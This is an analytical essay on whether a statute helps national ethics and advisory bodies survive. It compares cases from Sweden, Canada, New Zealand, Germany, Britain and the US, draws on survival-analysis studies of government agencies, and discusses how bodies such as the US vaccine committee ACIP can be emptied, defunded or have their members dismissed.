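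Custom probably explains most of the council's survival. Swedish ministries routinely send the reports of government inquiries to interested bodies for comment, which gives the council work and keeps officials used to hearing from it. The council also appears to continue unless a government decides to end it, so a government with no interest in medical ethics can leave it alone.

Sweden's council may also have lasted partly through luck. No government seems to have had a dispute with it comparable to the American one over stem cells, so the custom of keeping it has not been tested much. Its record is good evidence that an executive-created body can survive decades of ordinary politics, but provides little evidence about whether such a body would survive a government that wanted to abolish it.

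### Canada's agency had nothing to license

Canada's parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004. The act banned practices such as human cloning and created an agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, to license fertility clinics and embryo research. The agency closely resembled the HFEA in its statutory basis and planned licensing powers.

The licensing system never began because the health department did not complete the detailed regulations it required. The agency therefore opened in 2006 with no licences to issue. Meanwhile, Quebec's government argued in court that medical practice was a matter for the provinces. In December 2010 a closely divided Supreme Court struck down most of the provisions that Quebec had challenged, including the core of the licensing system. The federal government announced in its 2012 budget that it would close the agency, which shut later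 that year. The health department took over the remaining work.

The agency's mandate was defective because the federal parliament had given it a job that largely belonged to the provinces. It also lacked the protection that a licensing power gives a body once people depend on its licences, as British clinics depend on the HFEA's. Canadian clinics had never held a licence from the federal agency, so they could keep treating patients as before when it closed.

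### New Zealand closed one ethics body and kept another

New Zealand had two national bodies in overlapping fields, one created by cabinet and one required by statute. The government set up the cabinet body, the Bioethics Council (also called Toi te Taiao), in December 2002 on the recommendation of a royal commission on genetic modification (Sartor and Wright, *Toi te Taiao*, 2020). The council advised on the cultural, ethical and spiritual aspects of biotechnology, and based its advice on discussions with the public.

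The Labour government that created the council lost power in late 2008. On 8 March 2009, RNZ's *Bioethics Council to be disbanded* (2009) reported that the cabinet would approve the closure the next day to save money. The council had nine members, four full-time staff and a budget of about NZ$1.3 million a year. The Ministry for the Environment's *Statement of service performance for the year ended 30 June 2009* confirms that the cabinet decided to abolish it that month. The council was still active and had begun planning a public discussion of nanotechnology a few months earlier.

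On 11 March the environment minister, Nick Smith, gave two reasons for abolishing the council in a statement that Pick-upau (2009), a Brazilian environmental group, reposted. He said that Labour had left a NZ$26 million gap in his ministry's budget, and that other government committees were already doing some of the council's work. The committees he named included an advisory committee at the Ministry of Health, apparently the statutory ethics committee. The council's whole budget was about a twentieth of the gap.

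The Bioethics Council (2009) rejected the charge of duplication, citing an independent review that found no other government body had its broad range or its focus on public deliberation. The Nathaniel Centre's *Bioethics and Politics*, an editorial from a Catholic bioethics institute, makes a similar case by comparing the council with the government's advisory committee on assisted reproduction. The committee consulted the public on specific proposals to write guidelines, while the council held open-ended discussions where people could raise their own concerns.

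The council's defenders had a good case that its work was different, but the difference also made the council easier to close, because nobody was waiting for its next report before treating a patient or starting an experiment. The council said that the government had followed much of its advice, but that influence did not give anyone outside government a practical need for it. The Nathaniel Centre complains that the government could end the council by a simple political decision, without consultation. The minister's statement came only three days after the first press report, which left the council's supporters almost no time to organise.

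The other body, the National Ethics Advisory Committee, is still working. Section 92 of New Zealand's *Healthy Futures (Pae Ora) Act 2022* requires the health minister to appoint a national committee to advise on ethical issues in health. The minister must also present the notice of appointment and the committee's annual report to parliament. When the 2022 act replaced the 2000 act that created the committee, a clause carried the committee over with its existing members.

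The committee also sets the ethical standards that health and disability researchers must meet, and local ethics committees judge applications against them. According to the National Ethics Advisory Committee's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2026), the committee published guidance in April 2025 on ethical decisions in epidemics and was preparing advice the minister had requested on experimental treatments. The Ministry of Health advertised for new members in February 2026.

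Members of New Zealand's committee serve staggered terms of up to three years. Under its terms of reference, they stay in office until their successors arrive, a rule that Germany's Ethics Council lacks. Yet the chair, deputy chair and another member left in August 2024, and replacements did not come until November. The committee cancelled a meeting and slowed its work under an acting chair. Because terms were staggered, enough other members remained for it to meet in October, when seven attended, one more than the minimum.

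The committee is not especially independent either. It agrees its work programme with the minister, who can also reconstitute it, and the health ministry employs its staff. It had planned to consult on its revision of the research standards in 2023, but a shortage of resources delayed the work. The statute guarantees that a committee exists and reports, but leaves most other decisions about it to the minister.

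This pair is some of the better evidence that a statute matters. The same government believed that the two bodies' work overlapped, and it closed the one it could close without a bill. Any government that wants to remove duplication quickly has a reason to do the same. But the statutory committee also had standards in daily use, and it belonged to a different ministry from Smith's, which had the budget gap, so closing it would not have saved his ministry any money.

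### The statute that did not protect the Māori Health Authority

The 2022 act also created the Māori Health Authority, or Te Aka Whai Ora, to improve Māori health and reduce inequality in the health system. It began work in July 2022. A coalition led by the National Party took office in late 2023 and soon introduced a bill to abolish the authority. Science Media Centre's *Māori Health Authority to be disestablished* reports that the government planned to put the bill through all three stages in one day.

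Parliament began debating the bill to abolish Te Aka Whai Ora on a Tuesday afternoon in late February 2024, under a procedure for urgent bills, and had passed it by the next day. Te Ao Māori News' *Parliament passes bill to disestablish Te Aka Whai Ora* (2024) notes that this left the opposition little time to work out what the bill meant for Māori. The health minister, Shane Reti, accepted that Māori had worse health but argued that a system focused on need would still reach them. The authority closed at the end of June, two years after it opened.

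In Britain, the need for a bill gave defenders of HSSIB, the patient safety investigator, fifteen months to change ministers' minds. New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, and a government with a majority there can pass a bill within days under the urgent procedure. The protection a statute gives therefore depends on how hard it is to pass another one. By that measure, an act of the US Congress gives much more protection than an act of the New Zealand parliament.

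The ethics committee survived, and section 92, which provides for it, shows no amendments as of October 2026, although Parliament has amended the 2022 act several times. In 2024 and again in 2026, Parliament rewrote the preceding section, on a Māori health advisory committee. The ethics committee and the separate health authority for Māori had the same kind of legal protection, in the same act, and faced the same government. Their outcomes differed because the coalition objected to the health authority but had no objection to an ethics committee.

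The act requires the head of the health ministry to review how it is working at least every five years. The first review, due by the middle of 2027, is another chance to reconsider the committee.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

An ethics body can last without a statute, as Sweden's council has through five transfers of power. The French committee started with a decree and gained a statute once it had proved useful, though its founder stayed in office the whole time. Having a statute doesn't guarantee that a body will last. The Canadian agency and the Māori Health Authority both had one and were abolished, the former after losing its mandate in court and the latter because a majority wanted it gone.

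A statute can still save a body when the government has only a weak motive for abolishing it. New Zealand's ministers in 2009 wanted modest savings and less overlap, and passing a bill would have been a lot of work to save NZ$1.3 million a year. The British ministers who dropped their plans for the HFEA had similar motives. When the motive was strong, the New Zealand act of 2022 delayed the Māori Health Authority's abolition by only a few months.

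Whether a body continues or expires by default may matter as much as its legal form. The executive created both the Swedish council and the American commissions, but the council continues if ministers do nothing, while the commissions expired unless presidents renewed them. The two-year limit on the American commissions may therefore explain part of the apparent weakness of executive orders in the United States. An American president cannot simply copy the Swedish arrangement, because a statute sets that limit.

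To find out how often the rule holds, researchers have to count both the bodies that closed and those that lasted, across a whole government and over many years, because cases chosen for breaking the rule cannot show this.

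## What survival statistics show about government bodies

Averaging the lifetimes of government bodies is hard because many still exist when the data are collected. The German Ethics Council, for example, is 19 years old, and its final lifetime is unknown. Leaving it out of the average discards one of the longest lifetimes, while entering it as 19 treats it as if it had closed today. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare how long patients live, and the methods they use for it, called survival analysis, also work for government bodies.

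The termination rate is the number of endings divided by the total years in which the bodies existed and could have ended. Suppose one body closes after 4 years and another is still working after 16. Together they have one ending in 20 years, or 5 per 100 years. The surviving body, whose lifetime statisticians call censored, adds years but no ending. If the rate h stays constant, the share of bodies surviving after t years is e^(−ht), so at 5 endings per 100 years about 61 per cent last at least ten years.

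Most of the studies use a Cox model, which compares each terminated body with others that survived past the same age and estimates a relative risk for each characteristic. A relative risk of 0.5 for statutory bodies means that, at any age, they end at half the rate of executive-created bodies that match them on every other characteristic in the model.

### Are agencies immortal?

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman concluded in a 1976 book that American agencies, though not immortal, are very durable. He compared lists of the agencies in executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Only 27 of those on the first list, about 15 per cent, had gone by 1973. He found no difference in survival between agencies created by statute and those created by executive action.

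Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objects that Kaufman's comparison of agencies in 1923 and 1973 favours durable ones. It omits any agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. A comparison of 1973 with 2023 would likewise omit all the American bioethics commissions, since the first began in 1974 and the last expired in 2017.

Lewis instead followed agencies from their creation, using those listed in the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, that began between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59 per cent, misprinted in the article as 62) had ended by the close of 1997. His main model covers 6,477 agency-years, which gives a rate of 3.9 terminations per 100 agency-years.

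Many of these endings were reorganisations. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it disappeared from the directory, unless it had only changed its name or moved whole to another department. Its staff and some of its work often continued elsewhere. For example, the founding of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four older agencies, although the government was expanding its work against drugs. *Organizational Demography*, a reference entry, describes a broader view of endings, in which a new name alone can end an organisation's previous form, as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic control agency in 1998.

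### How much a statute helps

Agencies created by statute have lasted longer on average than those created by executive order. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, studied 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995. Those created by statute had lasted an average of 17.6 years, compared with 12.1 for those created by departmental order and 8.8 for those created by executive order. These averages understate how long agencies last because they do not correct for agencies that still existed.

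Until the 1980s presidents could also create agencies through reorganisation plans, which took effect unless Congress objected. These agencies had lasted an average of 18.6 years, slightly longer than the statutory ones. There were only 30 of them, and all are fairly old, so they had more time to build up a high average. Still, Congress's consent may protect an agency even when the president designed it.

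In his 2002 model, Lewis finds that agencies created by statute ended at about half the rate of those created by the executive. An agency's risk of being closed was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, because the agency then had fewer defenders who could block its closure.

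Agencies were at greatest risk of being terminated after one party had taken full control from the other. Lewis puts the increase in risk at 236 per cent, but he added the separate effects together. Effects in a Cox model should be multiplied, which makes the risk almost five times what it would otherwise have been.

By the same arithmetic, a statutory agency under a hostile president had about 0.8 times the risk of an executive-created agency under a friendly one. This assumes that a statute reduces the risk by the same proportion under every president. Lewis's model doesn't test that assumption, because it estimates the effects of a statute and a hostile president separately. The claim that statutes protect bodies through changes of government needs a direct test.

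Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tries to separate the effect of legal form from that of function. He uses much the same data as in his 2002 article, now covering 416 agencies and 250 endings. The new model accounts for whether an agency regulated, settled disputes or sold services, and whether a board ran it. The relative risk for statutory agencies is still about 0.54. A statute raised the chance of surviving fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and fifty years by 20 to 30.

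An agency's function independently affected its survival. Regulatory agencies had a 48 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, against 25 per cent for other agencies. Boards and commissions ended at about twice the rate of agencies with a single head, which is unfavourable for ethics bodies, since nearly all of them are boards. Temporary agencies ended at more than four times the rate of others.

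Lewis also found that agencies lasted longer when their heads served fixed terms or had to come from both parties. Neither rule makes an agency harder to abolish. He infers that these agencies last partly because the rules limit the president's influence, which keeps agency policies close to what Congress wants. This supports the idea that legislators protect what they have created. But few agencies had such rules, and the estimate for fixed terms is only weakly significant.

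Agencies created by statute may last longer for reasons other than the statute itself. Congress may write statutes for agencies that already have strong support, and those agencies might have lasted anyway. Lewis found that divided government at the time of founding could not explain the result, but he acknowledges that he had no measure of how much support each agency had from the people it served. The two kinds of agency also differed greatly in size. Among those with their own line in the budget, Howell and Lewis report an average initial request of $4.1 billion for statutory agencies and $174 million for those created by executive order.

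### The dangerous years

An older theory held that new agencies are the most vulnerable, because they have not yet built up clients and allies. Theories of agency design imply the reverse, that an agency is safest at first and loses protection as its founders leave office. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that neither pattern fits. They left out temporary agencies, which reduced the data to 398 agencies and 227 endings. The risk started low, peaked at around five years and then mostly fell. (Their conclusion puts the peak at twelve years, and their different models place it anywhere from two to twelve.)

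Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing or disloyal. Closing one is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait for evidence. Consistent with this, agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit, apparently because closures cost money in the short run. New Zealand, by contrast, closed its Bioethics Council in 2009 to save money, but a council with four full-time staff is much cheaper to close than a large agency.

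Carpenter and Lewis also report the strongest effect of a statute, with a relative risk of about 0.35. They compare agencies created by statute with those created by executive order, the least durable kind, whereas Lewis grouped the latter with agencies created by departmental order. The three estimates come from almost the same agencies, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### British bodies, including advisory ones

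The American studies exclude advisory bodies, which is their main weakness for this question. A closer match is Greasley and Hanretty's British study, *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (2016), which followed 723 arm's length bodies from 1985 to 2008. Together these bodies operated for 5,713 years in that period, and advisory bodies account for almost half of that total. Greasley and Hanretty found 420 endings, or 7.4 per 100 years of operation. They counted mergers and replacements as endings because a new body has to earn its reputation again.

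In the model, executive bodies and departments without a minister ended at 0.54 times the rate of advisory bodies (95 per cent interval roughly 0.42 to 0.70). Bodies set up to regulate had about half the risk of ending of bodies set up to represent particular groups. For bodies set up to provide expertise, the usual reason for an ethics council, the relative risk was 0.76, but the evidence for any difference was weak.

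These figures suggest that licensing bodies last longer than advisory ones, but they do not measure the effect of a statute. Greasley and Hanretty sorted bodies by type and purpose. Executive bodies often, but not always, have a statutory basis, and the model does not compare statutory advisory bodies with other advisory bodies.

Greasley and Hanretty's result on politics contradicts the American one. A body was no more likely to be closed under a government whose policies were far from those of its founders, though right-wing governments closed more bodies at most levels of public debt. They suggest that parties may spare each other's bodies to avoid retaliation, or that bodies adapt enough to satisfy new ministers. The period is also a limited test because the party in power changed only once, in 1997.

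By contrast, *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, finds that British ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not increase the risk of closure, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

The two British studies can both be right. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, which deliver services under ministers' direction. Greasley and Hanretty also measured how far apart governments' policies were, while James and colleagues looked at changes of minister, which happen much more often. James and colleagues found that agencies less dependent on government budgets were somewhat safer, which fits the experience of Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, which receives income from clinics.

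| Study | Bodies in model | Endings | Endings per 100 years | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 2002 | 423 | 251 | 3.9 | 0.48, statute against executive action |
| Lewis, 2004 | 416 | 250 | 3.9 | 0.54, statute against executive action |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 395 | 227 | 3.7 | 0.35, statute against executive order |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 | 420 | 7.4 | 0.54, executive or non-ministerial against advisory body |

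This table does not compare statutory advisory bodies with executive-created ones, the comparison that matters for most ethics councils. The American result may apply to them, since repealing an act takes a vote whatever the body's size. But a large agency also has staff, clients and contractors who resist its closure, and an ethics council has few of these. Small advisory bodies can also disappear much faster than these averages suggest. Between 2010 and 2022, Britain lost about an eighth of its arm's length advisory bodies every year, including some that became committees inside departments.

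### Counting the ethics bodies

The same method works for the ethics bodies of the United States, Germany and Britain. The table shows legal lifetimes from the founding act or order up to early December 2026. Lifetimes are approximate where only the years are known.

| Body | Legal basis | Function | Start | End | Years at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, US | Executive order | Advice | October 1995 | October 2001 | 6.0 |
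| President's Council on Bioethics, US | Executive order | Advice | November 2001 | September 2009 | 7.8 |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, US | Executive order | Advice | November 2009 | September 2017 | 7.8 |
| National Ethics Council, Germany | Cabinet decree | Advice | 2001 | 2007 | 6 |
| National Commission, US | Statute | Advice | 1974 | 1978 | 4 |
| President's Commission, US | Statute | Advice | November 1978 | March 1983 | 4.4 |
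| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, US | Statute | Advice | 1985 | 1989 | 4 |
| German Ethics Council | Statute | Advice | August 2007 | Still working | 19.3 |
| HFEA, Britain | Statute | Licensing | 1990 | Still working | 36 |

The three American commissions that Congress created had a termination rate of 24 per 100 years, compared with 14 for the three that presidents created, which contradicts the common claim that bodies created by statute last longer. The gap is wider when only working years are counted, because the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which Congress created, existed for about four years but worked for only one.

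Adding Germany and Britain reverses the result. Their two surviving statutory bodies have lasted a combined 55 years, which lowers the statutory rate to about 4 endings per 100 years.

| Group | Years at risk | Endings | Endings per 100 years | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American presidential commissions | 21.6 | 3 | 14 | 3 to 41 |
| American congressional commissions | 12.4 | 3 | 24 | 5 to 71 |
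| All four executive-created bodies | 27.6 | 4 | 14 | 4 to 37 |
| Statutory advisory bodies | 31.7 | 3 | 9 | 2 to 28 |
| All five statutory bodies | 67.7 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 13 |

Because so few bodies ended, the intervals for the underlying rates overlap heavily. Executive-created bodies ended at about 3.3 times the rate of statutory ones, but the interval for this ratio runs from about 0.5 to 22. In the American comparison, the congressional rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the presidential rate to thirteen times that rate. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the bodies were a random sample and their risk of ending stayed constant.

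### Why the rates mislead

The sample is far from random. The German council and the HFEA are well known partly because they have survived, so a comparison that starts with famous bodies repeats Kaufman's mistake. The worldwide count of 124 national ethics committees is similarly flawed because it includes only bodies that were active in 2010 or later. The table also leaves out the permanent advisory council that Congress provided for in 1974, because it seems never to have had members. Counting it would add a failure to the statutory side.

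The larger sample adds six bodies from France, Sweden, Canada, New Zealand and the American health department, whose Ethics Advisory Board closed in 1980. In this sample, executive-created bodies had 6 endings in 89 combined years, or 6.7 per 100 years, and statutory bodies had 4 in 134, or 3.0 per 100 years. The ratio of about 2.3 is close to what Lewis found for American agencies, but this may be chance, because the interval for the ratio still runs from about 0.5 to 11. Leaving out Sweden's council alone would raise the ratio to 4.3.

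The ratio depends heavily on how France's committee is counted. The committee worked under a decree for eleven years before it gained a statute, and the calculation above divides its years between the two groups. Classifying it by its origin, as the American studies do with agencies, reduces the ratio to 1.3. Counting all its years as statutory would raise the ratio to 2.8, but this would be a mistake because it would credit the statute with the years the committee had to survive before gaining it.

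Planned end dates also distort the comparison. Congress gave the National Commission and the President's Commission sunset clauses, so their short lives partly reflect what Congress intended. Presidents renewed the commissions they had created by executive order eight times in all, but no successor renewed any of them. A commission's risk of ending was very low while its founder was in office and very high soon after the founder left, so an average of 14 endings per 100 years is too high for the first period and too low for the second.

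The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of legal form from that of function. The HFEA, the only licensing body in the table, supplies more than half of the statutory years. Without it, the statutory rate doubles to about 9 per 100 years, and the rate for executive-created bodies is only about 1.5 times as high. Most of the remaining statutory years come from Germany, where coalition governments and broad support may have protected the council as much as the act did.

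Comparing bodies within one country removes some of these differences but leaves others. The American congressional commissions date from 1974 to 1989, and the presidential ones from 1995 to 2017, when Congress no longer created such bodies. The only German body in the table that ended was the council created by decree, and a statutory council with the same task replaced it. It is questionable to count this as a failure of the decree, because the government wanted to give the council's work a firmer basis.

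A better study would list every national ethics body at its founding, including the obscure ones, and follow each until it ended or the study stopped. It would record functions, planned end dates and changes of legal basis. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 65 endings to reliably detect a halving of the risk of ending, if the two legal forms are about equally common. The bodies counted here had ten endings. If other bodies ended at the same combined rate, reaching 65 would take about 1,450 committee-years of records, or roughly twelve years on each of 124 committees.

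## How a body can be emptied without being abolished

When termination rates are calculated, a body counts as surviving until it legally ends. By that measure, the American committee that recommends vaccines has survived since its founding in 1964. But by October 2026 it had not met for over six months, because a court had barred most of its members from serving. A government that cannot abolish a body, or wants to avoid an argument over abolishing it, can replace its members, leave seats vacant, withhold staff and money, narrow its mandate or ignore its advice. These steps usually don't need a vote in the legislature.

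### The removal of Elizabeth Blackburn

On 27 February 2004 the White House ended the terms of two members of Bush's bioethics council, the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Bush had invited Blackburn to join in late 2001, although she supported embryonic stem cell research that he opposed.

A week after the removal, *Reason as Our Guide* (Blackburn and Rowley, 2004) set out objections to two of the council's reports. Janet Rowley, another scientist on the council, and Blackburn had both joined only after Bush and the chair, Leon Kass, assured them that the council's statements would include their views. They write that the council declined several changes they requested to *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using medicine to improve healthy people. The report quoted a researcher who wanted to keep people alive forever, and the council would not add quotations from more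 typical scientists. The report also repeatedly linked longer life with lower fertility, though the council had research showing no necessary link. They thought the other report obscured how much stronger the evidence was for embryonic stem cells than for most adult ones.

A White House spokeswoman gave a different account, telling the Washington Post that the two members' terms had run out in January and that the president wanted people with different expertise and experience. She confirmed that all the other members' terms had run out too. Kass, writing in the same newspaper, denied that the changes were political.

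The White House could easily replace Blackburn and May because their terms had expired, but that doesn't explain why it chose them. Blackburn's criticism is an obvious motive, but it doesn't fully explain the choice. In November 2003 she and two other scientists on the council, Rowley and Michael Gazzaniga, had published a commentary urging people to read *Beyond Therapy* critically. Rowley and Gazzaniga kept their seats, while May, who had not signed the commentary, lost his. Still, scientists were already a minority on the 17-member council, and losing one weakened their side. The council lasted another five and a half years.

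### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. It is a scientific committee, but the law that governs it also governed the presidential bioethics commissions. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and chose new ones. According to California Insider, he said the committee would "no longer function as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas".

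The new members voted to downgrade the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns and for COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged these changes and the new appointments in court.

On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, ruled largely in their favour. He found that Kennedy had ignored the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement for a balanced membership and picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy barred 13 of the 15 members then on the committee from serving, set aside its votes under Kennedy and blocked the CDC's new childhood schedule. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Judge pumps brakes on RFK Jr.'s vaccine overhaul*, said the department looked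 forward to a higher court overturning the decision.

HHS appealed only against the ban on the 13 members. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes the hearing on 6 October. The government's lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because the court might block any new appointees too. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, criticised Murphy for not explaining what legal authority he had to bar the members. The medical groups' lawyer replied that the ban protected public health.

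The government has also raised arguments that would end this part of the case without a ruling on the members' qualifications. In a July filing, *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), it suggested that the appeals court might find that the medical groups had no right to sue over the appointments, or that an appointment is not a "final agency action", the kind of decision American courts can normally review. The court seems not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

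### The committee that HHS closed outright

By contrast, HHS ended its Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections on 31 March 2025. The committee had advised on difficult problems in clinical research since 2003. According to Public Citizen, a campaign group, its advice went to the office that oversees the ethics boards for research on people. In October 2026 the department's website still carried the closure notice, just above a present-tense description of the committee's work. HHS does not seem to have replaced the committee, and no court appears to have reviewed the closure.

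The closure was one of many. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that HHS disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, which strongly opposes the closures, counts 75 closures among 273 boards but seems to list the research protections committee twice.

ACIP's legal powers may explain why Kennedy replaced its members instead of closing it. Once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendations, they affect what insurers cover. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme provides for children, as IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) explains. A minister who replaces the members of such a committee gains the use of its powers, which would be lost if it closed. The research protections committee could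 only advise, so there was much less to gain by taking it over. Legal duties can therefore protect a body from abolition but also give ministers a reason to replace its members.

### Vacant seats, missing money and few meetings

Vacancies have also disabled ACIP. After the March ruling it cancelled two meetings, and HHS is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. The government blames the court for the empty seats, but the ruling was based on the members' qualifications and balance, so Kennedy could presumably have proposed vaccine experts and asked the court to accept them. Nobody has had to take responsibility for the gap, as in Germany in 2024, when parliament and government both named members late. A deadlock over appointments in the US Congress helped end a bioethics committee in 1989.

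Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, lists some of the work left undone, including advice on an early extra dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a former president of one society, told the same conference that the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee. They also lack the committee's legal power over what the children's programme covers.

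A government can also stop a body's work less visibly by withholding money. New Jersey's bioethics commission was permanent under state law, but by 1993 it had no funding. A federal department can do much the same by not organising meetings, since under the Federal Advisory Committee Act a committee may meet only if a federal official calls or approves the meeting. The advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, met on 41 days in 2024 but only 15 in 2025, by Public Citizen's count. The decline started well before Trump returned to office, as the FDA consulted its committees on 55 per cent of new drug approvals in 2010 and on 6 per cent in 2021.

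Public Citizen also marks more than two dozen HHS committees as "administratively inactive", meaning that they still formally exist but do no work. One was meant to advise on a long-term care insurance scheme that Congress repealed in 2013. One hostile president can't have caused all of this dormancy. Some of these committees probably lost their purpose years ago, and nobody removed them.

### Narrower mandates and ignored advice

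In June 2026, three months after Murphy's ruling, ACIP received a new charter. Walensky says it narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines and gives more weight to other ways of preventing disease. Critics fear it could help Kennedy further restrict access to vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. A court order on a committee's membership does not prevent such changes, and a department that must renew the charter every two years has regular chances to make them. Germany's government could not change the Ethics Council's tasks this way, because they are set out in the council's act.

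Ignoring a body is even easier. Bush set his stem cell policy in August 2001, three months before he signed the order creating his council. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained in *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that the White House had settled its positions on stem cells and on reproductive and research cloning without waiting for the council's advice. A president may hold firm moral views and still want a council to explore the subject for the public, so this is not quite the same as rejecting advice. But the council had little chance of changing Bush's mind on those questions.

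### What the law says about dismissing members

American law has long been unsettled on whether Congress can stop a president from dismissing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss executive officers at will, because he is responsible for how they carry out the law. Nine years later it made an exception in a case about William Humphrey, whom President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed such a dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had given no such reason. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

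In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court ruled against Roosevelt. It held that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause because their work was closer to that of a court or legislature than to that of the executive. From then on, a president could dismiss a protected official before the end of a term only for a reason in the statute, and the official could challenge the dismissal in court. Judges at first applied the decision broadly to multi-member boards, but later cases narrowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

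In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues on behalf of the United States, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power under him. The majority overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

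Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) also reports a separate 5–4 ruling that let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post while her case continues.

*Slaughter* changes little for most ethics advisers, because they never had protection against removal without cause. Obama could dismiss the members of Bush's council with a day's notice in 2009, and Kennedy removed the vaccine advisers a year before the ruling. Murphy's order against Kennedy concerned his choice of replacements.

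Congress might still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory commission. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. It cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. A commission that studies moral questions and reports to Congress fits this description fairly well, and better than one that advises the president. But the Court did not decide the point, and only five justices joined this part of the opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all but this part.

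A licensing body would almost certainly fall under the new rule, since it decides individual cases and enforces conditions. An American version of Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, could have the licensing duties that made the HFEA hard to close, but the president could still dismiss all its members at will. Even ACIP's power to decide what the children's programme covers might count as executive. Congress can therefore do less to protect the members of more powerful bodies.

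The ruling also makes Lewis's result on fixed terms a weaker guide to the future, because he studied agencies from a time when *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. Congress can still set fixed terms, but they now offer much less protection because a president can dismiss an official with executive power before the term ends.

Rules about who may be appointed therefore matter more than before. The vaccine case will help settle whether outside groups can enforce the balance requirement in court. If they can't, enforcement will depend mostly on the officials the rule is meant to restrain.

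### Is a long life a sign of influence?

A body may last because it avoids disputes. The cautious President's Commission of the early 1980s survived a change of party in the White House, while Clinton's commission took a side on stem cells and expired under Bush. Sweden's long-lived council seems never to have had a comparable dispute. The finding by James and colleagues that media attention put British agencies at risk is consistent with this explanation.

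These cases don't prove that caution keeps a body alive, because bodies also differ in how many disputes they face. The HFEA is a clear exception, since licensing requires it to make decisions. A cautious body can still have influence, as the President's Commission did when courts cited its report on life-sustaining treatment.

How long a body lasts is therefore weak evidence of its influence or failure. Better evidence would be whether officials changed a policy after a report, or judges and doctors used the report. The survival studies did not measure whether governments followed a body's advice.

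Caplan recommends that a new commission begin with important but less politically charged subjects, such as national health insurance, and earn some credibility before it takes on abortion, cloning or stem cells. But members may get used to avoiding difficult subjects and never reach them. Britain's fertility regulator could not postpone such subjects, because embryo research was part of its job from the beginning.

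### Reviving a shell

Defenders of statutes can reply that even an empty body is worth keeping, because a friendlier government can fill it again without creating a new one. The dates give this some support.

| Body | Clock starts | First meeting | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Commission, US | Act of November 1978 | January 1980 | 14 months |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, US | Order of October 1995 | October 1996 | 12 months |
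| President's Council on Bioethics, US | Order of November 2001 | January 2002 | 7 weeks |
| German Ethics Council, when founded | Act in force August 2007 | April 2008 | 8 months |
| German Ethics Council, after its 2024 gap | Most terms ended April 2024 | November 2024 | 6½ months |

Germany's council met within about five weeks of the naming of its new members in October 2024. It still had its staff, budget and four members. Bush's council started from nothing and met nearly as quickly, so a president who wants a commission and can create one by order gains little from reviving an emptied one. An existing body saves more time where a new one would need a statute, which can take years to pass. The table doesn't include those years.

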